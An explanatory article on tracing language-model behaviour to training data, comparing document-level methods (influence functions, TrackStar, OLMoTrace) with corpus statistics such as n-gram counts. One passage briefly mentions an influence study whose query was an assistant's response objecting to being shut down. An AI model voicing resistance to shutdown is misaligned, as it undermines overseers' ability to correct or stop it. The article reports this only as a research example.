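# Attributing language model behaviour to training-data statistics rather than single documents

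## What it means to trace a model's behaviour to its training data

Training data attribution is the attempt to link what a machine-learning model does to the data responsible for it. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that data is an enormous amount of text. Document-level attribution produces a list of training documents or passages, each with its own score or match. Statistical attribution links the behaviour to a property of the text as a whole, such as how often a name occurs or in what proportion two words follow the same phrase. Which form suits a given behaviour depends on how a model derives its predictions from text.

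### Tokens, predictions and counts

A language model handles text as tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50 to 200 thousand tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" is likely to be followed by "blue", "green" or "clear", but not by "refrigerator". To produce a sentence, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

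The probabilities come from pretraining, the long first stage of training. The training program works through the corpus, the whole collection of text, and at each position compares the model's prediction with the token that came next. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is zero when this probability is 1 and becomes very large as it approaches 0.

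These corpora run to trillions of tokens. Barolo describes Dolma, one of the few public ones, which holds three trillion tokens. Of these, 85.3% come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. Dolma's successor, *Dolma 3 Pool*, holds over nine trillion. It comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute that publishes its models together with their data. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually disclose little beyond the size of the corpus and its main sources, so anyone who wants to count things in a training corpus has to work with a handful of open models.

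A sequence of *n* consecutive tokens is an n-gram, and older language models consisted of little more than tables of n-gram counts. Such a model estimates the probability that a token follows a phrase by dividing the number of times the phrase occurs with that token after it by the number of times the phrase occurs at all. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) calls the full set of these ratios for a phrase its empirical next-token distribution. Modern models are neural networks and store no such table. But Izzo points out that a model that could represent any function would reach the lowest possible training loss by reproducing exactly these ratios. These ratios are therefore a kind of target for pretraining, which real networks reach only in part.

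Researchers can also count words that are not adjacent. Two names co-occur when they appear near each other in the same text, and co-occurrences are as easy to count as single mentions. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, report 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2. Such counts are aggregate statistics, meaning they are computed over many documents and barely change when any one document is removed.

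### Three counterfactual questions

Saying that a document caused an output is a claim about how the model would have behaved if it had been trained without that document, or with the document counting for more or less. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain that such a claim must specify three things: a behaviour to measure, a change to the data, and a training process that turns the changed data into a changed model. If any of these is unspecified, the claim has no definite meaning. Such claims are called counterfactual, a term that *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, defines simply as a comparison between models trained with and without a group of data.

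*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three changes to the training data, each of which raises a different question. Here *f* denotes the behaviour, such as the probability of a certain answer.

Removal measures how *f* changes when the model is retrained without document *z*: *f*(without *z*) − *f*(with *z*). For a single document, this difference is called the leave-one-out effect. Because training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, the effect should be averaged over several runs.

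Reweighting measures the effect of counting *z* slightly more. The weight of *z* is raised from 1 to 1 + ε, and the effect is the rate at which *f* changes as ε moves away from zero. Influence functions, the best-known family of attribution methods, estimate this rate without retraining.

Mixture replacement changes the proportions of the corpus rather than single documents. If the proportions change from *w* to *w*′, say from mostly news to mostly fiction, the effect is *f*(*w*′) − *f*(*w*).

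An answer to one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. Li and colleagues tested part of this on a classifier of clothing pictures, which was simple enough that they could compute the effects of removal and of reweighting exactly. The two still ranked the training examples differently because they are different quantities, not because of approximation error. Nobody can compute either exactly on a large language model, so it is easy to blame poor estimates when methods disagree, even if the methods measure different things.

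Removal also applies to sets of documents. The effect of deleting a whole set, called the group effect, may differ from the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists work on units from the token up to the whole domain, but finds that the vast majority of the literature scores individual training samples. A common shortcut for finding the most influential set is to score each document and take the highest-scoring ones, but this ignores every interaction between documents, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out. Deleting the set and retraining measures the group effect directly, but takes a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, checking attributions by retraining took about 5,700 hours of GPU time.

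### Causing an output and supporting it

In everyday use, attributing a statement means citing a source for it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from causal attribution. A corroborative source supports what the output says, whereas a contributive source is a training document that helped cause the output. Whether a document contributed is tested by comparing the model with one trained without it.

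Their running example is a model that gives the diameter of the Moon as 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy page with that figure supports the answer whether or not the page was ever in the corpus, and it would support the same answer from any other model. Contribution is a stricter matter. On one of the definitions that Worledge and colleagues propose, a training document contributed if, without it, the model would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers". If the model would have said "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute, because the length is the same. (Most existing methods use a cruder test and ask only whether the probability of the original wording would have changed.)

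A document that supports a fact may contribute little to a model's ability to state it. If a fact appears on ten thousand pages, the model could probably do without any one of them. Documents can also contribute without supporting the fact. Matlin and colleagues cite fact-tracing work in which influential documents never stated the fact in question but helped through general expectations about the names and relations involved. Even a word-for-word match between an output and a training document doesn't establish support or contribution. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for finding such matches, warns against reading them as causes or as supporting evidence.

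### The data attribution hypothesis

The search for contributing documents rests on a belief that Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, call the "data attribution hypothesis". They state it informally as the claim that specific behaviours of a model can be traced to a specific set of training examples. They add that the hypothesis makes a critical implicit assumption that this set is small compared with the corpus.

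Without the assumption that the set of examples is small, the hypothesis is close to a truism, because the entire corpus is also a set of examples and every behaviour of a model traces back to it. The list also has to be short to be useful. A person can read twenty documents, check them for errors, delete them or pay their authors, but can't usefully do any of this with twenty million.

If the assumption fails for some behaviour, the documents still cause it, since a corpus statistic is made up of documents. But naming them no longer explains much, because the behaviour depends on the proportion they make up or some feature they share. A more informative answer describes that proportion or feature. A leave-one-out effect near zero also becomes ambiguous, since the document might be irrelevant or might be one of millions that jointly fix the output. Kirchenbauer and colleagues drop the assumption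 and study the corpus rather than the trained model, measuring how densely the training text clusters around a test question.

### Blue, green and a fact stated once

A small calculation shows how much the answers can differ. A toy corpus has 1,000 documents, each containing the same phrase once. The next word is "blue" in 700 of them and "green" in 300, so a counting model gives "blue" a probability of 0.7.

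| Change to the corpus | Probability of "blue" | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700/1,000 = 0.7 | – |
| Remove one "blue" document | 699/999 ≈ 0.6997 | −0.0003 |
| Count one "blue" document twice | 701/1,001 ≈ 0.7003 | +0.0003 |
| Rebalance to half and half | 500/1,000 = 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Remove all 700 "blue" documents | 0/300 = 0 | −0.7 |

Rebalancing has more than 600 times the effect of removing one document. Ranking the documents would not help either, because all 700 "blue" ones have exactly the same score. Bringing the probability down to one half by deletion alone would require deleting 400 of them, and any 400 would do. The last row shows that adding up the scores underestimates the effect of deleting the whole group. The 700 leave-one-out effects of 0.0003 add up to 0.21, but deleting all 700 documents lowers the probability by 0.7. This is because each deletion also shrinks the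 corpus, so later deletions lower the probability by more than early ones.

The training data may also contain a fact that only one document states, such as the year a certain village was founded. The phrase introducing the year occurs once and the right year follows it once, so the counting model predicts that year with probability 1/1. Without the document, the count for the phrase is zero and the model has no prediction. A list containing only that document is therefore a complete explanation. Reweighting the document does not reveal this dependence, because counting it twice gives 2/2, which is still 1, and so the rate of change is zero.

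Something similar happens in real networks. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that, under the standard training penalty, the signal from a token shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of it, even when that token states the fact being investigated. Their example of an ordinary fact, that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, also falls between the two toy cases, since dozens of differently worded articles may state it. If fifty documents did, removing one would take the counting model from 50/50 to 49/49, leaving the probability unchanged, while removing all fifty would make it lose the fact. Fifty documents are still a tiny part of a corpus of billions, so the data attribution hypothesis holds for this fact, but testing one document at a time would not reveal that.

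Real models show the same contrast between common and rare text. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. They then compared models trained on a given document with models that were not, and scored the document by how much training on it raised the share of its tokens predicted correctly. An unusual news text in capital letters scored about 0.65. Two notices about stock options, nearly identical products of one template, scored about 0.04 each, because the models learned the same thing from other copies of the template. The models were small and went over their data 60 times, far more than usual, so the sizes of these gains may not carry over to a modern system. The scores also don't measure how a document affects answers to other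 questions.

A counting model also leaves out generalisation. Izzo notes that a string of twenty or more tokens seldom recurs in a corpus unless it belongs to a longer duplicate, so a network must also draw on similar phrases, and it might predict the village's founding year from the history of its neighbours. Researchers therefore have to find out whether a particular behaviour of a real model resembles the blue-and-green case or the village. Mathematical argument can show when single documents must have small effects, and comparing or correlating predictions with corpus counts can show how closely a model follows the statistics. Experiments that change the data and train again give stronger evidence about causes. Chan and colleagues change the frequency of country names, while *Under the Influence* (2026) compares models trained on the full data with counterparts trained after selected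 text was deleted.

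## Methods that name single documents: influence functions and verbatim matching

An influence function estimates how strongly an output depends on a given training document. Verbatim matching, which is far quicker, finds documents that contain the same words as the output. Researchers have applied both to models with billions of parameters. Both methods return a ranked list of documents, but only the influence function's ranking estimates how much the output depends on each one.

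### The influence formula

Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce J(θ), the average of the penalty L(z, θ) over all N training documents *z*. The derivation assumes an idealised case in which training reaches the single setting θ* that minimises J. At θ*, the gradient of J (the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter) is zero.

Suppose *z* now receives a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The lowest point moves to a new setting θ(ε), and the gradient of the new total must be zero there:

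∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, a square table with one row and one column for every parameter. It contains the rate at which each slope of J changes as each parameter moves. To get from the parameters to a behaviour *f*, such as the log-probability of a certain answer, one multiplies by the gradient of *f*:

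influence of *z* on *f* = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) starts from this formula. Because J is an average over N documents, adding one more copy of *z* means setting ε to 1/N, and deleting *z* means setting ε to −1/N. The predicted change in *f* is the influence multiplied by ε.

The training gradient, ∇L(z, θ*), points in the direction in which the penalty on *z* rises fastest. The minus sign reverses it to give the direction in which extra training on *z* would push the parameters. The query gradient, ∇f(θ*), points in the direction that strengthens the behaviour. A document supports the behaviour if its push agrees with the query gradient, and works against the behaviour if the two are opposed. The inverse Hessian rescales the push before this comparison. The same push moves the parameters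 a long way where J is almost flat but hardly at all where J curves steeply, because there the rest of the corpus holds them in place.

For the toy corpus of 700 "blue" and 300 "green" documents, a model with a single parameter θ can give "blue" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Training settles at p = 0.7, where the training gradient of a "blue" document is p − 1 = −0.3, the Hessian is p(1 − p) = 0.21, and the query gradient of *p* is also 0.21. The influence is −0.21 × (1/0.21) × (−0.3) = 0.3, so one more copy among 1,000 documents raises the probability by 0.0003, just as direct counting did. For a "green" document the training gradient is 0.7, and an extra copy lowers the probability by 0.0007.

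A fact that only one document states is harder to handle. Training drives *p* towards 1, so the Hessian p(1 − p) shrinks to zero, which has no inverse. Real networks have a similar problem in many parameter directions at once.

### Approximating the Hessian

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries, too many for any computer to store, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The formula's assumptions also fail. The loss of a large network has no single lowest point, because many different settings fit the training data equally well, and training usually stops before it reaches any of them. Grosse and colleagues therefore use the Gauss-Newton Hessian G instead, whose curvature is never negative. They add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, which guarantees that an inverse exists.

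Influence functions still require multiplying the inverse Hessian by a gradient. LiSSA, an older algorithm, approximates this product iteratively. It often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it must start over for every new query.

EK-FAC, a 2018 approximation that Grosse and colleagues adapted to large language models, simplifies the table itself. It treats the layers of the network as independent, which leaves one block of the table per layer. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming signals are independent of the gradients at the layer's output, so two small tables can replace the block. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the block would have a trillion entries, while the two small tables have a million each. EK-FAC uses these tables to find a set of directions in parameter space, then re-estimates the curvature along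 each direction from sampled gradients. This correction is the "E" in the name, for "eigenvalue-corrected". In tests on a model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and much faster once there were several queries.

To save computation, Grosse and colleagues cover only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and treat the attention layers, which combine information across tokens, as fixed. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) gives an idea of how much accuracy this loses. On a language model with about 1.6 million parameters in these layers, EK-FAC's accuracy score was 0.61 when it covered both kinds of layer and 0.52 when it covered only the feed-forward layers. Another approximation, Arnoldi, did poorly and used about 120 times as much computation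 for each pair of query and document.

Gradient similarity is the crudest option. It leaves out the Hessian, which amounts to assuming that the curvature is the same in every direction, and scores a document by the dot product of its gradient and the query's gradient. Documents with large gradients, often long and irrelevant ones, therefore rank at the top for almost any query. Scaling every gradient to unit length removes much of this problem.

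TrackStar lies between the two. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, process the gradient of each document or query as follows:

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z, θ) / √V)

V holds the typical squared size of the gradient for each parameter, and dividing by its square root stops a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating. P is a random projection, which compresses billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. R is a small approximation of the Hessian, estimated partly from the documents and partly from the queries. It reduces the weight of whatever all the queries share, such as the wording "is located in the following country". TrackStar then scales each G to length one and takes the dot product of the document's G and the query's G.

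Computing training gradients for every document in the corpus still takes about as much computation as pretraining, which cost millions of dollars for large models in 2023. Grosse and colleagues reduced the number of documents. Sometimes they preselected the 10,000 passages with the greatest word overlap with the query, which risks missing passages related only in meaning. Otherwise they scanned about 10 million unselected passages, handling many queries in a single pass. TrackStar's compressed gradients do not depend on the query, so Chang and colleagues could compute them once and store them. Their index of 365 million passages takes up 87 terabytes.

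### What the estimate measures in a neural network

For simple models such as logistic regression, influence estimates agree well with the result of deleting an example and retraining, but for neural networks they often don't. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the disagreement into five parts.

| Part | Where the estimate departs from retraining |
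|---|---|
| Warm start | Retraining begins from the original starting parameters, while the estimate concerns settings close to the finished model |
| Proximity | Damping keeps the new parameters near the old ones |
| Non-convergence | An unfinished model would also improve on all the other data with further training, and the estimate leaves this out |
| Linearisation | The formula replaces a curve with a straight line |
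| Solver | The inverse is only approximate |

The last two are ordinary errors, and they were small. Most of the disagreement came from warm start, proximity and non-convergence, which change the quantity being estimated.

Bae and colleagues then defined the quantity that the estimates do approximate, and named it the proximal Bregman response function. It adjusts the finished model's parameters so that the model fits document *z* less well, while penalising changes in its predictions on the training data and large movements of the parameters. In effect, this edits a finished model rather than reconstructing a training run in which the document never appeared.

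Their experiments show that influence estimates can differ greatly from the results of retraining. They trained small networks on pictures of handwritten digits, deleted random examples one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with the actual ones. For a plain network, the estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with retraining from the finished parameters, and 0.98 with the proximal Bregman response function. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the corresponding correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. They tested only 20 deletions per network, and chance variation between training runs may account for some of the mismatch, but a method that predicted retraining well should not produce correlations around zero.

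The linearisation error became large in one case, when Bae and colleagues removed a greater share of the training examples. The linear approximation suits tiny changes in the data and is least reliable for deleting large groups of examples, but those deletions matter most when a behaviour depends on proportions in the training data.

Later work has mostly accepted this account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes the original formula as performing poorly in practice and presents the proximal Bregman version as a remedy. Grosse and colleagues also checked EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman version, since retraining a large model without one passage was not feasible. They leave open how well that version captures what happens in training, and expect it to miss abrupt reorganisations inside a network.

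### How much influence one document has

Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto made the first influence-function estimates for large language models. Their four models had 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and all were far smaller than the largest models of the time.

Influence was very uneven, but it was not confined to a few documents. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the scanned passages carried between 12% and 52% of all the positive influence, depending on the query. Because the scan covered millions of passages, that 1% still amounted to tens of thousands, and often more than half of the positive influence lay outside it.

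The absolute size of the scores is more informative. On Grosse and colleagues' scale, a score of 1 means that adding a copy of the passage to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole response by *e*, or about 2.7. Among the eight queries they plotted for the largest model, no passage reached 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The responses were many words long, so their probability depended on much more than a factor of 2.7. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these responses from the combined effect of many passages. But they scanned only part of the corpus and could have missed a more influential passage.

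The most influential passages also changed with model size. In one query, an AI assistant refused to trade off helpfulness against harmlessness, saying this would encourage "a race to the bottom". The top passage for the smallest model was a comment about parody that happened to contain the same phrase, while the top passage for the largest model discussed how to design an agent's goals so that it avoids damaging its surroundings. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes a related test that used a response in which an assistant objected to being shut down. When the response was translated into Korean and Turkish, the same English passages kept much more of their influence in larger models than in smaller ones.

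More strangely, a passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response. When the order was reversed, its influence fell almost to zero, even though a human reader would get the same information from it.

### Passages that state a fact and passages that teach it

Chang and colleagues measured how often influential passages state the fact in question. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages with 160 billion tokens. They then searched all 365 million passages of C4 for each of 5,415 facts, such as which country a certain college is in.

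One baseline for TrackStar was BM25, a standard formula for text search. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight, and doesn't use the language model. A second baseline, Gecko, compares texts using a separate model trained to recognise similar meanings.

The comparison used two kinds of measure. The first was whether the search found a passage that states the fact. This included the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first such passage. A method scores 1 if that passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For the second, causal kind, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the answer rose. They averaged this increase over the top ten passages for each fact.

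| Method | Fact-stating passage in top ten | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| Gradient similarity, unscaled | 1.5% | 0.003 | 0.04% |
| Gradient similarity, scaled to length one | 39.3% | 0.252 | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | 2.11% |

Plain text search was much better at finding text that states the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times the effect on the model. In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, Chang and colleagues also trained on sentences labelled as stating the fact. These raised the probability of the answer by 0.52%, against 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose. Text that states a fact can therefore have less effect on the model than text that doesn't, so TrackStar's failure to find fact-stating text is not simply a defect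 of the method.

The causal measure somewhat favours gradient methods, because one extra training step moves the parameters along the passage's gradient, which is close to what these methods calculate. The measure shows how the passage can change a finished model, but not what the model would have been like if it had never been trained on the passage.

The passages that TrackStar chose explain part of the gap. Of its top ten, 62% contained at least part of the answer's name. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have been guessing from the first name. When the question was about the native language of a man with a Dutch name, the first passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Some passages were irrelevant, such as a notice for a podcast episode about comics when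 the question was about the city where Cadillac was founded.

The share of top passages that stated the fact also depended on how often the fact occurs in the corpus. It was nearly 40% for facts with 100 to 1,000 occurrences, but lower for the most frequent facts, those with 10,000 or more. Ambiguous test questions account for part of this drop. Chang and colleagues also suggest that a model learns very common facts early, so the gradients of the passages it learned them from have almost vanished by the end of training. If so, influence scores taken from a finished model are weakest for the facts that the corpus repeats most.

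Attribution methods can also become much less accurate as the number of candidates grows. TRAK, an earlier method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when it had to pick the right sentence from about 300 candidates, but only 0.001 when it had to pick from 19.6 million. Success on a small set of candidates is therefore poor evidence that a method will work on a real corpus.

### Facts and calculations

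Factual questions are a favourable case for document-level attribution, because a single document can contain the answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared them with simple mathematical questions. The study used EK-FAC to rank 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model received 40 factual questions and 40 that required reasoning, such as two-step sums or finding the slope of a line through two points.

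For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Ruis and colleagues attribute the lower figure for facts to more obscure questions, such as the year in which the Beinecke Library opened. The sample did contain some of the missing arithmetic. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found intermediate results in documents outside the top 500.

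The influential documents for mathematics contained methods instead. For all 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, whatever the numbers, while most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. "Pages that show how to calculate a slope" describes this pattern more briefly than a list of documents and covers every question of that type.

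The results are mixed on whether reasoning depends on more documents than factual recall does. Relative to the amount of information in the response, single documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts. But in the 35-billion-parameter model, the top documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, which is the reverse of what Ruis and colleagues had expected. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times before it remembers it, which would spread the influence over more documents. Noise is another possible explanation, because the top document for the mathematical question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to the question.

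The sample is also a small part of the models' training data. If the models retrieved their arithmetic answers from very rare documents, a random sample would miss most of those documents. Ruis and colleagues think such retrieval is unlikely for elementary arithmetic, and the recurring documents support their view, but the rankings alone cannot rule it out.

### How far the methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested whether 12 attribution methods rank documents similarly, as they would if they all measured the same thing. The methods belong to four families, based on gradients (including a version with the Hessian), the model's internal states, similarity of meaning according to a separate model, and the words that texts share. They fine-tuned seven language models (trained them further on a smaller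 set of examples) on each of five datasets, then scored 1,000 documents with every method for each of the 35 resulting models.

Methods from the same family agreed at most moderately on the full ranking, and methods from different families agreed little. The correlation between gradient-based methods and methods based on similarity of meaning was negligible. This held for all seven models, so it is unlikely to be due to a quirk of any one model.

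An easier test is to predict which of two documents a method will rate as more influential. Schoenegger and Roth trained a simple classifier to do this from another method's scores, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when one method measured shared words and the other measured similarity of meaning. These figures may overstate how well the methods agree, because the classifier can learn for each query that a high score from one method goes with a *low* score from the other.

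The study covers fine-tuning data and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and results for pretraining could differ. It also doesn't establish which method is right. But users should expect the top ten documents to differ from one method to another. Text search, in particular, may be a poor way to preselect documents for a gradient method.

### Finding exact matches in 4.6 trillion tokens

Verbatim matching is much faster than influence functions because it does not estimate influence. Ai2's OLMoTrace searches the entire training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, about 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues found that this took an average of 4.46 seconds for a response of 458 tokens.

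The speed comes from a suffix array. Take a tiny corpus: "the sky is blue the sky is green". One can start reading at any of its eight words and continue to the end, which gives eight strings. The suffix array lists the eight starting points in the alphabetical order of these strings:

1. blue the sky is green
2. green
3. is blue the sky is green
4. is green
5. sky is blue the sky is green
6. sky is green
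7. the sky is blue the sky is green
8. the sky is green

All occurrences of a phrase are now next to each other. "Sky is", for example, takes up lines 5 and 6. A program can find them by repeatedly checking the middle of the list and discarding the wrong half. For trillions of tokens, this takes about 40 steps. The same index can also be used to count how often a phrase occurs, by counting the matching lines.

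The array is just as useful for phrases that do not occur in the corpus. "Sky is grey" would fall between lines 6 and 7, so one of those two lines must share the longest beginning with it. Here it is line 6, which shares "sky is". A single search therefore finds the longest match from any starting point, without trying every possible length.

OLMoTrace runs this search from every token of the response in parallel. It keeps the maximal matching spans, which are matches not contained in a longer match. A span can't begin or end mid-word or continue past the end of a sentence or line.

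Many of these spans are commonplace, so OLMoTrace filters them. For each span, it multiplies the frequencies of the span's tokens in the training data. The product, called the span unigram probability, is low when a span is long or contains rare words. OLMoTrace keeps the spans with the lowest values, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the response, or 23 spans for a 458-token response. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans, but this led to less relevant documents.

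For each remaining span, the tool retrieves up to ten passages that contain it, chosen at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping spans, combines passages from the same document, and uses BM25 to rank the documents by their similarity to the user's prompt and the response together. Liu and colleagues used a language model as a judge, which rated the top document relevant in 63% of cases.

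A user can see, for instance, that a phrase about the Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair occurs word for word in the training data, and can open the source web page to help check the claim. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes, but still call it likely that overlapping text had some influence. They describe this as a heuristic, and their evaluation covers only speed and relevance. Because the display is limited to ten passages, a phrase with 12 occurrences looks the same as one with 12 million, although removing the displayed documents might matter in the first case and could hardly matter in the second.

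### Where matching fails

An exact match breaks as soon as one word changes. Programmers often rename the variables in code they copy, and a language model may do the same to suit its user. To imitate this, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code, replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, and tested whether OLMoTrace could still find the originals.

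With 60-token fragments, OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank was 44.3%, while Gurioli and colleagues' own system, which compares overall similarity before details, reached 89.6%. With 480 tokens, the figures were 67.3% and 99.3%. This comparison may somewhat overstate the gap, since the description suggests that only half of the fragments for their own system had changed names. OLMoTrace did better only on seven-token fragments, which seldom contain a changed name. In a longer fragment, every changed name cuts a span in two, and the short pieces occur in many other files. Every fragment had a true source in the collection, so the absence of a long match is weak evidence that a model did not draw on a particular text.

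The same caution applies to a study of moral judgments. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) had OLMo-2-32B reason step by step about whether various actions were permissible, and traced 26,382 of its English responses with OLMoTrace. Only about 3.1% of the tokens belonged to matching spans, and the share was nearly the same for correct and incorrect judgments. The matches were mainly in the reasoning and seldom in the final decision. Farid and colleagues take this as a sign that the model generalises from varied material instead of reproducing it. The low overlap is evidence against word-for-word copying, but close paraphrase would also produce low overlap, as the renamed code shows.

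The decisions rarely match, partly because of how the tool works. A decision may consist of a word or two, such as "permissible", which countless documents contain. The filter selects for long and unusual spans, so it would normally discard it. Keeping it would not help much, because the user would see ten random documents that contain the word. The model's decision depends on whether it gives "permissible" a higher probability than the alternative, and a passage that contains one of the two words does not explain why their probabilities differ.

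## Mathematical arguments about single documents and aggregate statistics

For an idealised model, one can work out exactly where the probabilities of "permissible" and its alternatives come from, and how much a single document can change them.

### From the training penalty to a table of proportions

The proof that an unrestricted model reproduces the empirical next-token distribution (ENTD) takes only a few lines. Suppose a phrase occurs *n* times in the corpus and token *v* follows it *n*ᵥ times, a share of *p*ᵥ = *n*ᵥ/*n*. The model gives *v* the probability *q*ᵥ after this phrase. Over these *n* positions, the total penalty is

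−Σ *n*ᵥ log *q*ᵥ = *n* [ −Σ *p*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ + Σ *p*ᵥ log(*p*ᵥ/*q*ᵥ) ]

where the sums run over the tokens that follow the phrase. The first sum in the brackets is the entropy of the shares. It depends only on the corpus, so no model can reduce it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra penalty for using *q* instead of *p*. Because log *x* is never greater than *x* − 1,

−Σ *p*ᵥ log(*p*ᵥ/*q*ᵥ) = Σ *p*ᵥ log(*q*ᵥ/*p*ᵥ) ≤ Σ (*q*ᵥ − *p*ᵥ) ≤ 0

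The divergence is therefore never negative, and is zero only when *q*ᵥ equals *p*ᵥ for every token. An unrestricted model can choose its probabilities separately for each phrase, so it reaches the lowest total by matching the shares for every phrase. In the toy corpus of 700 "blue" and 300 "green" documents, the average penalty is 0.611 if the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.7, 0.693 at 0.5, and 0.765 at 0.9.

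The result depends only on the corpus's counts, so two corpora with the same counts produce the same model. This is a weaker statement than it seems because the table of counts also covers long phrases. A phrase as long as a document usually occurs only in that document, so the complete table contains nearly the whole corpus. The result is informative mainly for phrases that recur often.

Actual training also minimises a slightly different penalty. The Pythia models, an open family that Izzo studied, read the corpus in windows of 2,048 tokens, and each prediction uses all the earlier text in its window. A phrase is therefore the whole context only when it begins a window. Strictly, the best table would count only those occurrences, about one in 2,049, but Izzo found that the models come closer to the ordinary ENTD. Neither table has an entry for a phrase missing from the corpus, whereas a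 neural network makes a prediction after any phrase.

### Sufficient statistics

Statisticians call a summary of data sufficient if the rest of the data adds no information about the quantity of interest. For example, to estimate how often a coin lands heads, one needs the number of tosses and the number of heads, but not the order of the results.

Similarly, a statistic *T* of the corpus is sufficient for a model's behaviour *f* if any two corpora with the same *T* produce the same *f*. The entire corpus is always a sufficient statistic, so the interesting ones are much smaller than the corpus and can be computed without training the model.

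The two counts, 1,000 and 700, are sufficient for the counting model's probability of "blue". Exchanging any documents for others should therefore leave the behaviour unchanged as long as the counts stay the same, and experimenters can test this. A neural network uses the same parameters for all phrases and can't set its probabilities one phrase at a time, so the derivation doesn't give a sufficient statistic for it. A count may still be approximately sufficient, but only experiments can establish that.

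### One document among a thousand

Let *k* = *pn* of the *n* documents contain "blue". Deleting one of them changes the counting model's probability from *k*/*n* to (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), a fall of

*k*/*n* − (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) = (*n* − *k*)/(*n*(*n* − 1)) = (1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1)

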